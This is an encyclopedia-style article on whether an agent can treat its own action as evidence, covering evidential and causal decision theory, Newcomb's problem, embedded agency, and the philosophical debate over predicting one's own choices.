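# Learning about one's own decision procedure: can an agent that models itself use its own action as evidence?

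## What it means to use one's own action as evidence

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. In the standard account, the agent gives each possible outcome a probability and a utility, a number for how much it would like that outcome, and takes the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. This is harder to apply when the agent has a self-model, meaning beliefs about what it will do, than when its beliefs concern only the rest of the world. An agent with a self-model can treat its own choice as evidence. It can learn about the action's effects, and perhaps also about whatever led it to act that way or about other agents who think as it does. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about how much of this evidence an agent may use in choosing, and researchers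 in artificial intelligence took up the problem around 2010, when they tried to write down programs that reason about their own code.

### Conditional expected utility

An option is an action that the agent could perform and is now considering. Let a stand for an option, o for a possible outcome and U(o) for the utility of that outcome. The conditional probability of o given a is the share of a's probability that falls on cases where o happens too:

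P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

The fraction makes sense only if P(a) is above zero. The conditional expected utility of the option is the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by these probabilities:

E[U | a] = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the probabilities have to depend on the option. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that passing adds 10 to his utility, studying subtracts 1, and he passes with probability 0.9 if he studies and 0.4 if he does not. Studying then has a conditional expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, compared with 4 for not studying.

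The denominator P(a) is an act probability, which is the probability a deliberating agent assigns to taking one of its options. Its size does not affect the result. An option the agent thinks very unlikely can have a high or low conditional expected utility, depending on what the agent believes would accompany it.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by E[U | a], the expected utility given the action. To evaluate an action, an agent that follows EDT supposes that it performs the action and updates all its beliefs accordingly, including its beliefs about what led to the action. The problem is that a conditional probability measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, though the first toss does not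 affect the second.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by the expected utility of what they would cause and ignores what they merely indicate. A common way to formalize this, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, uses a graph with arrows from causes to effects. To intervene on an action, written do(a), the agent cuts the arrows that lead into the action, sets the action to a, and recalculates only what lies downstream. It then compares E[U | do(a)] across its options. For a student deciding whether to study, conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same answer if studying goes with passing only because it helps. If talented students are also more likely to study, conditioning attributes part of talent's effect on passing to studying, while intervening does not.

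In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) introduced philosophers to the case in which the rules disagree most, and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

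| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) analyzes Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. If dollars are treated as utility, the agent expects 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 conditional on taking one box, and 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000 conditional on taking both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore recommends taking one box. A causal reasoner notes that the money is already there or already absent, so neither option changes the probability p that the opaque box is full. One box is worth p × 1,000,000 and both boxes are worth p × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

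The disagreement arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the agent thinks the prediction is right with probability q whichever option it takes, taking one box has the higher conditional expected utility when q × 1,000,000 is more than (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which holds for any q above 0.5005. The philosopher David Lewis gave a slightly more general form of this threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), where he argued that the puzzle is less exotic than it looks because the prisoner's dilemma is two of Newcomb's problems side by side.

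In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares give the players $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the four amounts in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice replacing the prediction. Lewis argues that the copy need not be trying to predict anybody. On his account, a replica of the agent in a replica of its predicament is an excellent predictive process, and the puzzle requires only that the agent's choice have no effect on what the replica does.

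An agent that follows EDT cooperates with its copy because it expects $1,000,000 if it cooperates and $1,000 if it defects. CDT recommends defection. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that CDT reaches this recommendation by considering impossible cases. If both players are the same deterministic program with the same inputs, one cannot cooperate while the other defects. But a CDT agent holds the copy's action fixed when it intervenes on its own, so it gives weight to that combination.

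Lewis was not persuaded by this kind of likeness. He would take the thousand however reliable the predictor was, because doing so would not affect whether he got the million. An obvious objection is that people who reason like Lewis mostly leave with $1,000. Causal theorists answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some add that it may be rational to train oneself beforehand to take one box, even though doing so is irrational at the time of choice. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the complaint that the problem is unfair, since the predictor responds only to what the agent will choose and not to how the agent reaches that choice. Neither side has an argument here that the other must accept. They agree on the arithmetic and the facts of the case, but disagree about whether the agent should consider the correlation between choice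 and prediction when deciding.

### An agent inside its own model

So far we have assumed that the agent has a usable probability for everything, including its own action. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain why that is a strong assumption. They compare two agents. One plays a video game from outside, and can look for the best result by considering what each button press would do in the game. The other is an embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about, so a full model of the world includes a model of the agent. Its choice is a fact about that world like any other, and the agent will make only one choice.

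What the agent can know about that fact depends on the kind of uncertainty it has. Ordinary uncertainty concerns what the agent's observations have left open, such as how a hidden coin landed. Logical uncertainty concerns facts that logic or computation already settles but that the agent has not worked out. Someone who has not yet added 6,288 and 1,048 is logically uncertain about the sum, even though they need no further observations to find it. The output of a known program on known inputs is the same kind of fact.

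Standard probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth. It therefore describes a logically omniscient agent, one that already believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Suppose such an agent knows its own program and inputs, and the program is deterministic and will return a. This output follows logically from what the agent knows, so it assigns probability 1 to a and probability 0 to the other option, b. To find the conditional expected utility of b, the agent must divide P(o and b) by P(b) for each outcome o. This gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent cannot work out from its beliefs what would happen if it did b.

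The agent could leave out any option to which it assigns probability zero, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's formal statement of EDT. But then an agent that is certain it will take $1 rather than $100 has only one option to evaluate, so it takes the $1, as it was certain it would. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with noticing, in 1977, that extreme act probabilities can lead such an agent to do anything.

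Intervening avoids the division because do(b) sets the action regardless of its probability. But it requires a causal graph in which the action is a single node that can be set by hand. Soares and Fallenstein observe that an accurate description of a machine contains transistors and no such node. They imagine an agent that might overheat and whose options differ in how much computation they take. A graph that treats the choice as an indivisible event may omit the details that determine whether the machine overheats.

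Another way out is to drop the assumption of omniscience, which no real agent satisfies. An agent that has not finished computing its own output can give "my program returns b" a probability such as 0.3, and every conditional probability is well defined again. Logical induction, a method published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, makes this idea precise. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the difficulty remains. An agent that is not omniscient may still find out what it is going to do, as in the five-and-ten problem, where a program searches for proofs about its own choice between two banknotes. Even a well-defined conditional probability can be a very poor guide to action.

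### Why a small probability is not enough

An agent's hardware can always fail, so perhaps it should never be quite certain of its action. Suppose an agent must choose between option a, which pays 5, and option b, which pays 10 to an agent in working order. It gives b a probability of 0.1%. It also believes that it would take b only if it had malfunctioned, and that a malfunctioning agent gets 0. Then:

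- P(b and malfunction) = 0.001, and P(b and working) = 0
- P(malfunction | b) = 0.001 / 0.001 = 1
- E[U | b] = 1 × 0 + 0 × 10 = 0
- E[U | a] = 5

The agent takes a, although a working agent that took b would get 10. Experience will not correct its belief about b, because acting on that belief makes it true. Working agents with these beliefs never take b, and the broken ones that do get nothing, as the agent expected.

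Raising the 0.1% to 5% doesn't help either if malfunctions account for all of the 5%, because P(b) cancels out of the calculation. The result depends on how much of P(b) comes from a working agent. If that share were w, E[U | b] would be 10w, and b would look better than a once w exceeded one half. Intervening to set b from outside, by contrast, gives the agent no evidence about its own condition, so the chance of a malfunction stays at 0.1%, and E[U | do(b)] = 0.999 × 10 = 9.99.

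In a simplified version of Yudkowsky and Soares's Cosmic Ray Problem, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, in which case it must pay $1,000 for a check-up. If the agent nearly always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is evidence of the ray and means a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1. An agent that nearly always takes the $100 regards taking the $1 as evidence of the ray and expects to lose $999 by it, so it takes the $100. The agents face the same payoffs and the same physics but start with different self-models, and each agent's choice confirms the self-model it started with.

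The example stipulates that the agent expects to take the $1, and a defender of EDT can fairly ask how any sensible agent would come to expect that. Demski and Garrabrant do not claim that machines will commonly get stuck in this way, and they point out that people hold similar beliefs without harm. Someone who knows she will take the larger of two sums may think she would have to be blind to take the smaller, and she still ranks the options correctly despite this absurd belief. Such a belief does harm only when it is about the better option, but nothing in the rule "maximise E[U | a]" prevents that. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that undefined probabilities were never the main problem. The agent wants to know what would follow if it took an action, but its conditional belief reflects what could lead it to take that action.

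### Three questions about self-prediction

The cases above raise three questions, and an answer to one does not supply answers to the others.

The philosopher Isaac Levi held that an agent may not assign probabilities to its own acts while deliberating, because deciding what to do rules out predicting what one will do. If he is right, E[U | a] is undefined during deliberation, since its denominator, P(a), has no value. CDT does not need P(a), but the philosopher James Joyce, who defends CDT, sees no reason why a deliberating agent should not have opinions about its own acts.

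*Are the agent's conditional beliefs about actions it does not take reliable?* In the malfunction example, the agent has a legitimate probability for b and its arithmetic is correct, but it never observes a working agent taking b, the one case that would count against its belief about b.

Newcomb's problem isolates the question of whether an action may count as evidence about things it does not cause. EDT and CDT recommend opposite actions even when the agent is undecided about which boxes to take and its belief that predictions are right 99% of the time rests on a long record of other people's choices.

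Either blanket answer to the last question leads to a worse outcome in one of the cases. An agent that considers only the effects of its action takes the 10 in the malfunction example but defects against its own copy, while an agent that counts every correlation cooperates with the copy but takes the 5. Yudkowsky and Soares want to keep the link with the copy and drop the link with the malfunction. Their functional decision theory tries to do this by intervening on the output of the decision procedure instead of on the physical act. The agent must then work out what else would be different if a computation returned a different output from the one it actually returns, and they concede that nobody yet has a satisfactory account of how to do this.

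## Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice: the debate since 1977

In 1977 Spohn argued that it makes no sense to ascribe to deliberating agents probabilities for the acts they are choosing among. Levi defended the same view from 1989 and coined its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". For example, a waiter may think it 70% likely that a regular customer will order red wine. According to Spohn and Levi, the customer herself should assign no probability to ordering it while she is still choosing, even if she knows her own habits better than the waiter does.

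### What deliberation is supposed to crowd out

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis, that an agent facing a choice gives none of its options a probability of zero or one, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all. Many philosophers have accepted some form of the weak thesis, including Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of EDT. Fewer have defended the strong thesis, most prominently Spohn and Levi.

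Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, objects that Rabinowicz's weak thesis is so strong that it is false. Someone choosing between tea and coffee may be certain that she will have one or the other, and this is already a prediction about her choice with probability one. Levi admits that this is a quibble. He also points out that probability zero is not the same as impossibility, since an agent choosing among infinitely many equally likely options would give each one probability zero without ruling any out. His own weak thesis requires only that the agent regard every option as a serious possibility. The two versions of the weak thesis hardly differ when there are two or three options, but the distinction matters to Levi because his main argument for the strong thesis depends on what the agent takes to be possible.

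Both theses concern only the choice now being made. Levi allows people to predict what they will choose next week, just as they predict what others will choose. Some plans depend on such predictions. Rabinowicz describes a game in which a player can stop at once and collect 9, or go on and collect 10 if the other player cooperates and she makes the right move at the end. She has a reason to go on only if she can predict her own last move.

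The strong thesis also leaves conditional probabilities alone, such as the probability of passing an exam given that one studies. But it affects many beliefs that are not about actions. For any event E whose probability depends on whether the agent does a,

P(a) = [P(E) − P(E | not a)] / [P(E | a) − P(E | not a)].

An agent who has all the probabilities on the right-hand side therefore has a probability for the act too. *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek 2016) is the most sustained attack on the thesis, and Hájek finds such consequences hard to accept. Liu and Price quote one of his examples in *Heart of DARCness* (2019). A man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On the strong thesis, he can have no opinion about how likely she is to worry.

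Rabinowicz thinks that EDT can survive the strong thesis, even though its usual formula divides by P(a). The theory ranks options by conditional probabilities, and an agent could hold these as basic judgments instead of calculating them as ratios. Someone can be sure that a glass will break if she drops it, yet have no opinion on whether she will drop it. Levi agrees that a theory of this kind survives, but thinks Jeffrey's original version does not, because Jeffrey assigned probabilities to acts as freely as to anything else. Basic conditional probabilities would also give an agent that is certain of its action a defined value for the alternative, where the ratio formula gives 0/0. They would not help the agent in the malfunction example, whose conditional belief was well defined but misleading.

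### Betting on one's own choice

Spohn and Levi both start from a common way of measuring belief. If an agent will pay up to 45 for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains, its betting rate for rain is 45/100, or 0.45, and many decision theorists treat that rate as its probability for rain. The rate should be the same for any modest sum, so the agent should also pay up to 4.50 for a ticket that pays 10 if it rains.

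Now suppose the ticket pays out if the agent itself does a. Doing a is worth 7 to the agent, and its only other option, b, is worth 10. A bet on a adds its net gain, the payout minus the price, to the value of doing a, so a becomes the better choice once the net gain is more than 3. The bets below adapt an example of Rabinowicz's.

| Price | Payout | Price ÷ payout | Net gain | Value of a with the bet | Does the agent bet? |
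|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 2 | 9 | No |
| 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 5 | 12 | Yes |
| 90 | 100 | 0.90 | 10 | 17 | Yes |

The agent refuses one bet at 0.67, accepts another at the same rate, and accepts a third at the much worse rate of 0.90. No single rate separates the bets it accepts from those it refuses. Spohn concludes that the agent has no betting rate for a and therefore, if probabilities are betting rates, no probability for a.

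Rabinowicz objects that an agent would be rash to pay 90 for the last ticket unless it was sure it would then do act a, since betting on an act is not the same as deciding to do it. An agent certain of its own rationality could be sure of this, but it would then also be certain which option it was going to take. The weak thesis rules out that certainty, and Spohn can hardly defend the strong thesis by denying the weak one.

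The argument does not need certainty. If the offer of a generous bet on a only makes the agent more likely to do a, it still changes the probability that it was meant to measure. But this version is too broad, because it applies equally to future acts. If someone offers a man a large bet today on whether he will go for a walk tomorrow, he becomes more likely to go, and few would conclude that he had no idea beforehand whether he would. Rabinowicz considers a way for Spohn and Levi to avoid this problem, which is to imagine that the man forgets the bet as soon as he makes it, so that it gives him no motive to walk. This would not work for a present choice, since an agent that decides about the bet and the act at the same moment has no time to forget.

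In the end Rabinowicz grants that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options. But he argues that it can still have probabilities for them, because a probability measures strength of belief, and beliefs guide more than betting. Joyce, in his 2002 paper on Levi, likewise held that act probabilities are hard to measure but not incoherent.

Rabinowicz even describes an arrangement that would measure an agent's probabilities for her own acts. Suppose a woman thinks it 30% likely that she will do a. She commits herself to trade a ticket that pays 100 if she does a, but she has no idea whether she will have to buy it or sell it, so she gains no new motive for or against a. At a price of 30 she expects to break even either way. At 40 she would expect to lose 10 if she had to buy, and at 20 she would expect to lose 10 if she had to sell. If she judges the commitment by the worse of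 its two expected values, she accepts only a price of 30, which matches her probability. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is very rare, and that on Levi's own rule for choosing under uncertainty she would refuse even at 30. But he only wants to show that act probabilities could have some connection with betting, and the arrangement does that.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain why the betting argument can still seem conclusive. In the theory that Frank Ramsey set out in 1926, a degree of belief is a disposition to choose some gambles over others. The theory derives beliefs from choices, and it has no place for a degree of belief about one of those choices. The strong thesis therefore holds within Ramsey's theory. Liu and Price add that anyone who wants act probabilities can easily extend the theory to include them, for example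 by giving the agent a phone that estimates what the agent will do next.

### Whether act probabilities have any use

Spohn's shorter argument was that a decision maker takes the act he likes best, however probable it is, so assigning the act a probability is of no use. He later told Rabinowicz that this argument was the source of the thesis's intuitive appeal.

Rabinowicz answers that being useless is no reason for a belief to disappear. Someone who had good evidence on Monday that she would probably accept a job still has that evidence when she sits down to decide on Tuesday, and starting to deliberate does not discredit it. He also thinks such beliefs are useful, since an agent can save time by giving less thought to unattractive options that it is unlikely to take. Spohn replies that this treats decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate, which he thinks it is not. Some later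 theories do use act probabilities in the process of reaching a decision.

Joyce agrees with Spohn that act probabilities play no part in justifying a choice, and he thinks reasoning of the form "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always fallacious. But he wants to use act probabilities to explain how a decision leads to an act. Let dA be the agent's decision to do A. An agent that regards A as under its control believes that it will do A if it decides to and will not if it decides against, so P(A | dA) = 1 and P(A | d¬A) = 0. If it also has a probability for dA, it must give A the same probability. Liu and Price point out that if conditional probabilities can be basic, the conditional beliefs alone don't commit the agent to any probability for dA. Joyce therefore needs a separate reason for including P(dA), and he finds it in a model of deliberation where the agent's confidence in "I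 decide to do A" rises as A comes to look better than the alternatives. When that confidence reaches certainty, the agent has decided.

Levi's argument is about vacuity of a different kind. He holds that act probabilities would leave the principles of rational choice with nothing to do. Take the same two options, with a worth 7 and b worth 10, and offer the agent a ticket that costs 5 and pays 5 if it does b. The agent can now choose among four combinations:

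- b with the ticket: 10 + 5 − 5 = 10
- b without the ticket: 10
- a with the ticket: 7 − 5 = 2
- a without the ticket: 7

An agent that does b loses nothing by buying the ticket, even at a price equal to the payout, so the agent's betting rate for b is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent is certain that it will do b, and by the weak thesis, a is no longer one of its options. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so an agent's only options are ones it would be rational to take, and a principle of rational choice never rules anything out. Levi finds this intolerable and gives up act probabilities to avoid it.

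Rabinowicz replies that someone may be willing to do two things together but not to do one of them without the other. A driver stuck behind a slow truck may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he had better not accelerate. Similarly, an agent may be willing to do b and buy the ticket, but not to buy the ticket when it is unsure of doing b. Levi answers that there is no room for doubt in the case he describes, since the agent controls both the act and the bet and can choose the combination. He seems right, but if the agent pays the full 5 because it controls the outcome, the price reflects that control and is little evidence of how confident the agent was beforehand that it would do b. Liu and Price make much the same point about all bets on one's own present choice.

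In 2007 Levi wrote that he had always meant his conclusion to depend on equating probabilities with betting rates, although he had not stated this in his original presentations. He also allowed that an agent could coherently assign probabilities to its own acts, provided it did not use them to calculate expected values. He regarded such probabilities as a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Joyce, on the opposite side, had called them "a kind of epiphenomena in decision theory". By this stage they disagreed mainly about whether decision theory should include act probabilities that have no effect on the choice.

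### Predicting what is up to oneself

Many people accept the thesis for reasons that have little to do with bets. To choose among options, an agent has to regard them as open and up to it. But predicting its choice seems to mean regarding that choice as already settled by its character, habits and circumstances. Levi holds that if an agent is certain it won't take an option, that option is unavailable to it, even if the agent believes that the act is within its power.

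This is controversial, because a customer may be certain that she won't steal the tips from a café table, since the idea will never cross her mind, and still believe that she might take them if she thought about it. Rabinowicz credits a similar observation to the philosopher Erik Carlson. In any case, Levi's principle supports only the weak thesis. An agent that thinks it is 70% likely to do a has not ruled out b, so a defender of the strong thesis has to explain what is wrong with assigning that probability.

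Hájek sees nothing wrong with an agent having probabilities for her own choices while she deliberates. Agents usually have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do, including evidence of their own inclinations, and it would be odd if the onlookers could have probabilities and the agent could not. He also objects that the strong thesis makes probabilities change in a way that standard Bayesian theory does not allow. Someone may have a probability for ordering red wine before she begins to deliberate and another after she has decided, but on the strong thesis she has none in between. Neither the loss of her probability nor its return comes from learning something and conditioning on it.

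In *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek in the same volume, Vavova accepts most of his criticisms but says he missed the best version of the thesis. Hájek called the argument from agency "wishy-washy" and parodied it. Vavova, following the philosopher Berislav Marušić, tries to present it fairly, using a harder choice than which wine to order. A woman is thinking of training for a marathon, but in the past she has kept only about 30% of her exercise resolutions. If she believes she will see the training through, she believes against her evidence. If she believes she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. In a second case, she would certainly keep up the training, but places in the race are assigned by a lottery that gives her a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on her running in both cases. Vavova thinks the woman should treat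 them differently, because whether she trains is up to her, unlike the result of the lottery. If she treats her own persistence as a matter of luck, she makes a factual mistake and may bring about the failure she predicts.

Vavova argues that deliberation "complicates" prediction, not that the woman should have no probability of success. The 30% is relevant to a deliberating agent, but in a different way than to the bookmaker. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit, for example, can use the figure to choose a good time and arrange support. This thesis is more plausible than the strong one, but Vavova acknowledges that it is a different claim. It gives up the ban on act probabilities. The 30% also largely concerns months of later choices about whether to train, and Levi never denied that people can predict their later choices.

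### The argument from transparency

Liu and Price try to defend something closer to Levi's thesis. They begin with Hájek's complaint about vanishing probabilities. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. A constable who reported that she was 75% confident would mislead his superiors, but he has no better number to give them. Any reasoner who takes time to revise her beliefs will have such gaps in her probabilities, so Liu and Price are not alarmed by another one during deliberation.

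The analogy removes an objection but does not show that deliberation must produce a gap. To show that, Liu and Price turn to what philosophers call the transparency of one's own mental states. A woman asked whether she believes it is raining normally looks out of the window, so she answers a question about her mind by considering the weather. The philosopher Richard Moran holds that people often answer questions about their own future acts in the same way. A woman asked what she is going to do considers what there is reason to do, and learns the answer by making up her mind. She could instead have studied her past behavior, as a psychologist might. Liu and Price argue that while an agent is learning what it will do by deliberating, it has set aside this second method.

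Their example is a guest at a bed and breakfast. The landlady asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. One morning she asks sarcastically whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. Since he is deciding about today's toast, the second question merely repeats the first.

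Liu and Price use transparency to argue that Joyce and Levi mostly agree. Joyce thinks that an intention consists partly of a belief that one will act, and that such a belief makes itself true. Where he describes a deliberating agent as growing more confident that it will do A, Ramsey or Levi would describe it as forming an intention to do A. In 2007 Joyce also endorsed the evidential autonomy thesis, his name for the view that an agent that regards itself as free may, while deliberating, ignore its evidence about what it is likely to do. Liu and Price take this to be the sound part of Levi's view under another name, but they think Joyce makes ignoring the evidence too optional, because on their account deliberating just is setting that evidence aside.

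Liu and Price are right that this dispute depends heavily on what "credence" means. An agent has probabilities for its own acts while it deliberates if the agent includes the phone in its pocket, but not if having a credence means being disposed to bet. However, this helps the critics more than Liu and Price suggest. They grant that a deliberator can carry a prediction of its own choice, and decline to count it as the agent's own because the predictor doesn't share responsibility for the decision. That may be a good reason, but the prediction can still be accurate and the agent can still read it.

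### Certain of a choice not yet made

In *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a draft on the Aristotelian Society's website, Hieronymi goes further than most critics and denies even the weak thesis. She thinks philosophers have focused too much on unhappy cases, in which people predict they will do something they ought not to do. In her happy cases, people are certain they will do what they have good reason to do, and then decide to do it.

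An obvious reply is that such people have already decided, and that their certainty comes from the decision. To answer this, Hieronymi imagines a woman whose certainty has another source. The woman is considering whether to adopt a child. A friend who knows her very well is sure that she will, and she believes the friend. But the decision is complicated, and she does not yet see the reasons as the friend expects her to, so she still has to make the choice that she confidently predicts. As she comes to see the reasons, she need not suspend her belief in the friend's prediction and, if anything, has more cause to trust it.

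Hieronymi thinks the weak thesis is appealing because it confuses two senses in which the future may be open. The future may depend on what we decide, or it may be uncertain. A decision makes sense only if the outcome depends on it, but the outcome need not be uncertain. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a disease that nothing she does can affect, so she is uncertain about the outcome but has no decision to make. For the woman considering adoption, the outcome is certain, but it depends on a decision that she is certain she will make.

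If this is right, Levi loses a premise of his vacuity argument, since he needed the weak thesis to get from "certain not to do a" to "a is not an option". Hieronymi's view fits less well with agents that choose by calculating expected utilities. She says that a person deciding whether to act need not, in any robust sense, entertain the future in which she doesn't act. That may be true of someone who weighs the reasons for an act until they seem sufficient. But an agent that follows EDT has to compare the act with its alternatives, and on the usual definition of conditional probability it cannot make that comparison once it is certain of the act.

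In the unhappy cases, Hieronymi does not tell people to ignore their predictions. Professor Procrastinate has good reason to write a review but also good reason to predict that he never will, so it may be sensible for him to decline the invitation. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, also rejects a general ban on using self-prediction in deliberation and looks for limits on its use. Hieronymi discusses White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's confidence sooner or later. If Pierre tells the secret now to impress popular people, he treats his weakness as an opportunity. His reasoning seems acceptable, though his prediction is the same, if he tells it now because it would do much more damage later. White's principle is that people should not use their expected failings to secure benefits that they would have to forgo if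 they were better. On this principle, the objection to telling the secret to impress people is to Pierre's reasons for acting, and it would stand however well founded his prediction was.

### Actions with no causes in the model

Spohn has since given the ban a causal interpretation, notably in a 2012 paper in *Synthese*. A variable in a causal graph is exogenous if no arrow leads into it, so that its value comes from outside the model. Spohn argues that an agent that assigns no probabilities to its options thereby treats its actions as exogenous.

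Suppose the student thinks it 50% likely that he is talented, and believes that he would study with probability 0.8 if talented and 0.2 if not. Then his probability of studying is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If he may not have a probability for his own action, he cannot keep all these beliefs. Spohn therefore removes the arrow from talent to studying. Once no arrows lead into the action, conditioning on it and intervening on it give the same result, because the action no longer carries information about its causes. The agent in the malfunction example would likewise drop the arrow from malfunction to action, value option b at 9.99, and choose it.

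Pearl and Price have reached similar views without Spohn's ban. Liu and Price quote Pearl, who holds that actions by their nature make statistical evidence about them irrelevant to the decision. They also quote an earlier paper in which Price, a defender of EDT, says that an agent treats its free actions as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects. Haim Gaifman derived the ban itself in 1999 from the circularity of choices that depend on predictions of themselves.

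Levi uses the same ban to argue that Newcomb's problem, as it is often stated, is not a proper decision problem. These statements specify how likely the agent is to choose as predicted. Suppose that the agent takes one box with probability 0.99 if the predictor expected one box, and with probability 0.01 if the predictor expected both. The agent then needs a prior probability that the predictor expected one box to work out what taking one box indicates about the prediction. If this prior is 0.5, taking one box makes it 99% likely that the opaque box is full. If it is 0.01, taking one box makes it only 50% likely. But these priors also fix the probability that the agent takes one box, at 50% and about 2% respectively, and the ban rules out such act probabilities.

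Levi's objection does not apply if the problem specifies how likely each prediction is given each choice. The agent can then calculate conditional expected utilities without act probabilities, and taking one box has the higher expected utility. It only has to give up any unconditional probability that the box is full. If act probabilities are banned, an agent can assign an unconditional probability to a past event or treat its present act as evidence about that event, but not both. Spohn's causal model uses the first option, and the conditional approach that Levi accepts uses the second. Banning act probabilities therefore does not settle whether an action can count as evidence about things it does not cause. Spohn himself came to favor taking one box, using a more elaborate theory in which the agent also models its own decision.

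### What survives of the ban

Spohn and Levi were right that an agent has no ordinary betting rate for an option it is considering, and that the bare probability of taking an option should not count in that option's favor. Their critics mostly accept both claims. But neither claim makes it impossible or irrational for a deliberating agent to hold a well-founded prediction of its choice, and Levi conceded nearly as much in 2007. Spohn makes a better case for withholding act probabilities with causal models. He recommends withholding them as a way to set up a decision problem, and an agent can do this while knowing what it usually does.

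Even as a recommendation, Levi's rule against predicting one's present choice has a limit, which Rabinowicz notes when discussing a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. The driver has to leave the highway at the second of two exits that look alike, but he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Whether he should drive on now depends partly on what he would do at the next exit. He will have the same beliefs there and reason in the same way, so any estimate of what he would do there is also an estimate of what he is about to do now. Levi allows him to predict his later choice but not his present one, and in this case he cannot do the first without doing the second.

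## How self-knowledge changes what an act is evidence for: work since the 1980s

An agent that knows why it is inclined to act may learn less from acting than an onlooker would. In the early 1980s, defenders of EDT argued from this that EDT gives strange advice only to agents with poor self-knowledge. They claimed that an agent that knows its own mind learns nothing from its act about things the act does not cause, so EDT and CDT recommend the same choice.

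### The tickle defence

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking does no harm. A lesion causes both cancer and an urge to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often than other people. Suppose that half the population has the lesion, that 90% of people with it and 10% of people without it feel the urge, and that people smoke exactly when they feel the urge. Then:

- P(smoke) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5
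- P(lesion | smoke) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9
- P(lesion | abstain) = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1

Suppose smoking has a utility of 10, cancer has a utility of −100, and everyone with the lesion gets cancer. For an agent whose only statistics are that 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers get cancer, the expected utility is 10 − 90 = −80 if it smokes and −10 if it abstains. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should abstain, although abstaining cannot remove a lesion.

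Now suppose the agent notices that it has the urge. Its probability for the lesion rises to 0.9 before it acts. Neither smoking nor abstaining would then change that probability, because the choice is evidence about the lesion only by being evidence about the urge. The agent now expects −80 if it smokes and −90 if it abstains, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT already did.

If everyone with the urge smokes, the probability of having the lesion given the urge and abstaining is undefined (0/0). The example therefore has to include a few people who feel the urge but abstain for reasons unrelated to the lesion. Nine in ten of them will have the lesion.

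Newcomb's problem has no obvious counterpart to the urge. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) describes an agent who feels a tickle in his little finger exactly when the million is in the opaque box. Once he knows whether he feels the tickle, his choice gives him no further evidence about the money, so he takes both boxes. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in 1981 and 1982 that a rational agent does not need a real tickle, because knowing its own beliefs and desires has the same effect. Philosophers call this knowledge a metatickle.

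Eells assumed that something about the agent, C, influences both its act and the prediction. But C can influence a rational agent's act only by giving it beliefs and desires that make the act look best. Let T be a full description of those beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes the assumption as

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).

Once the agent knows T, the presence of C makes no difference to the probability of act A. Independence is symmetric, so A makes no difference to the probability of C, and therefore none to the probability that the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box.

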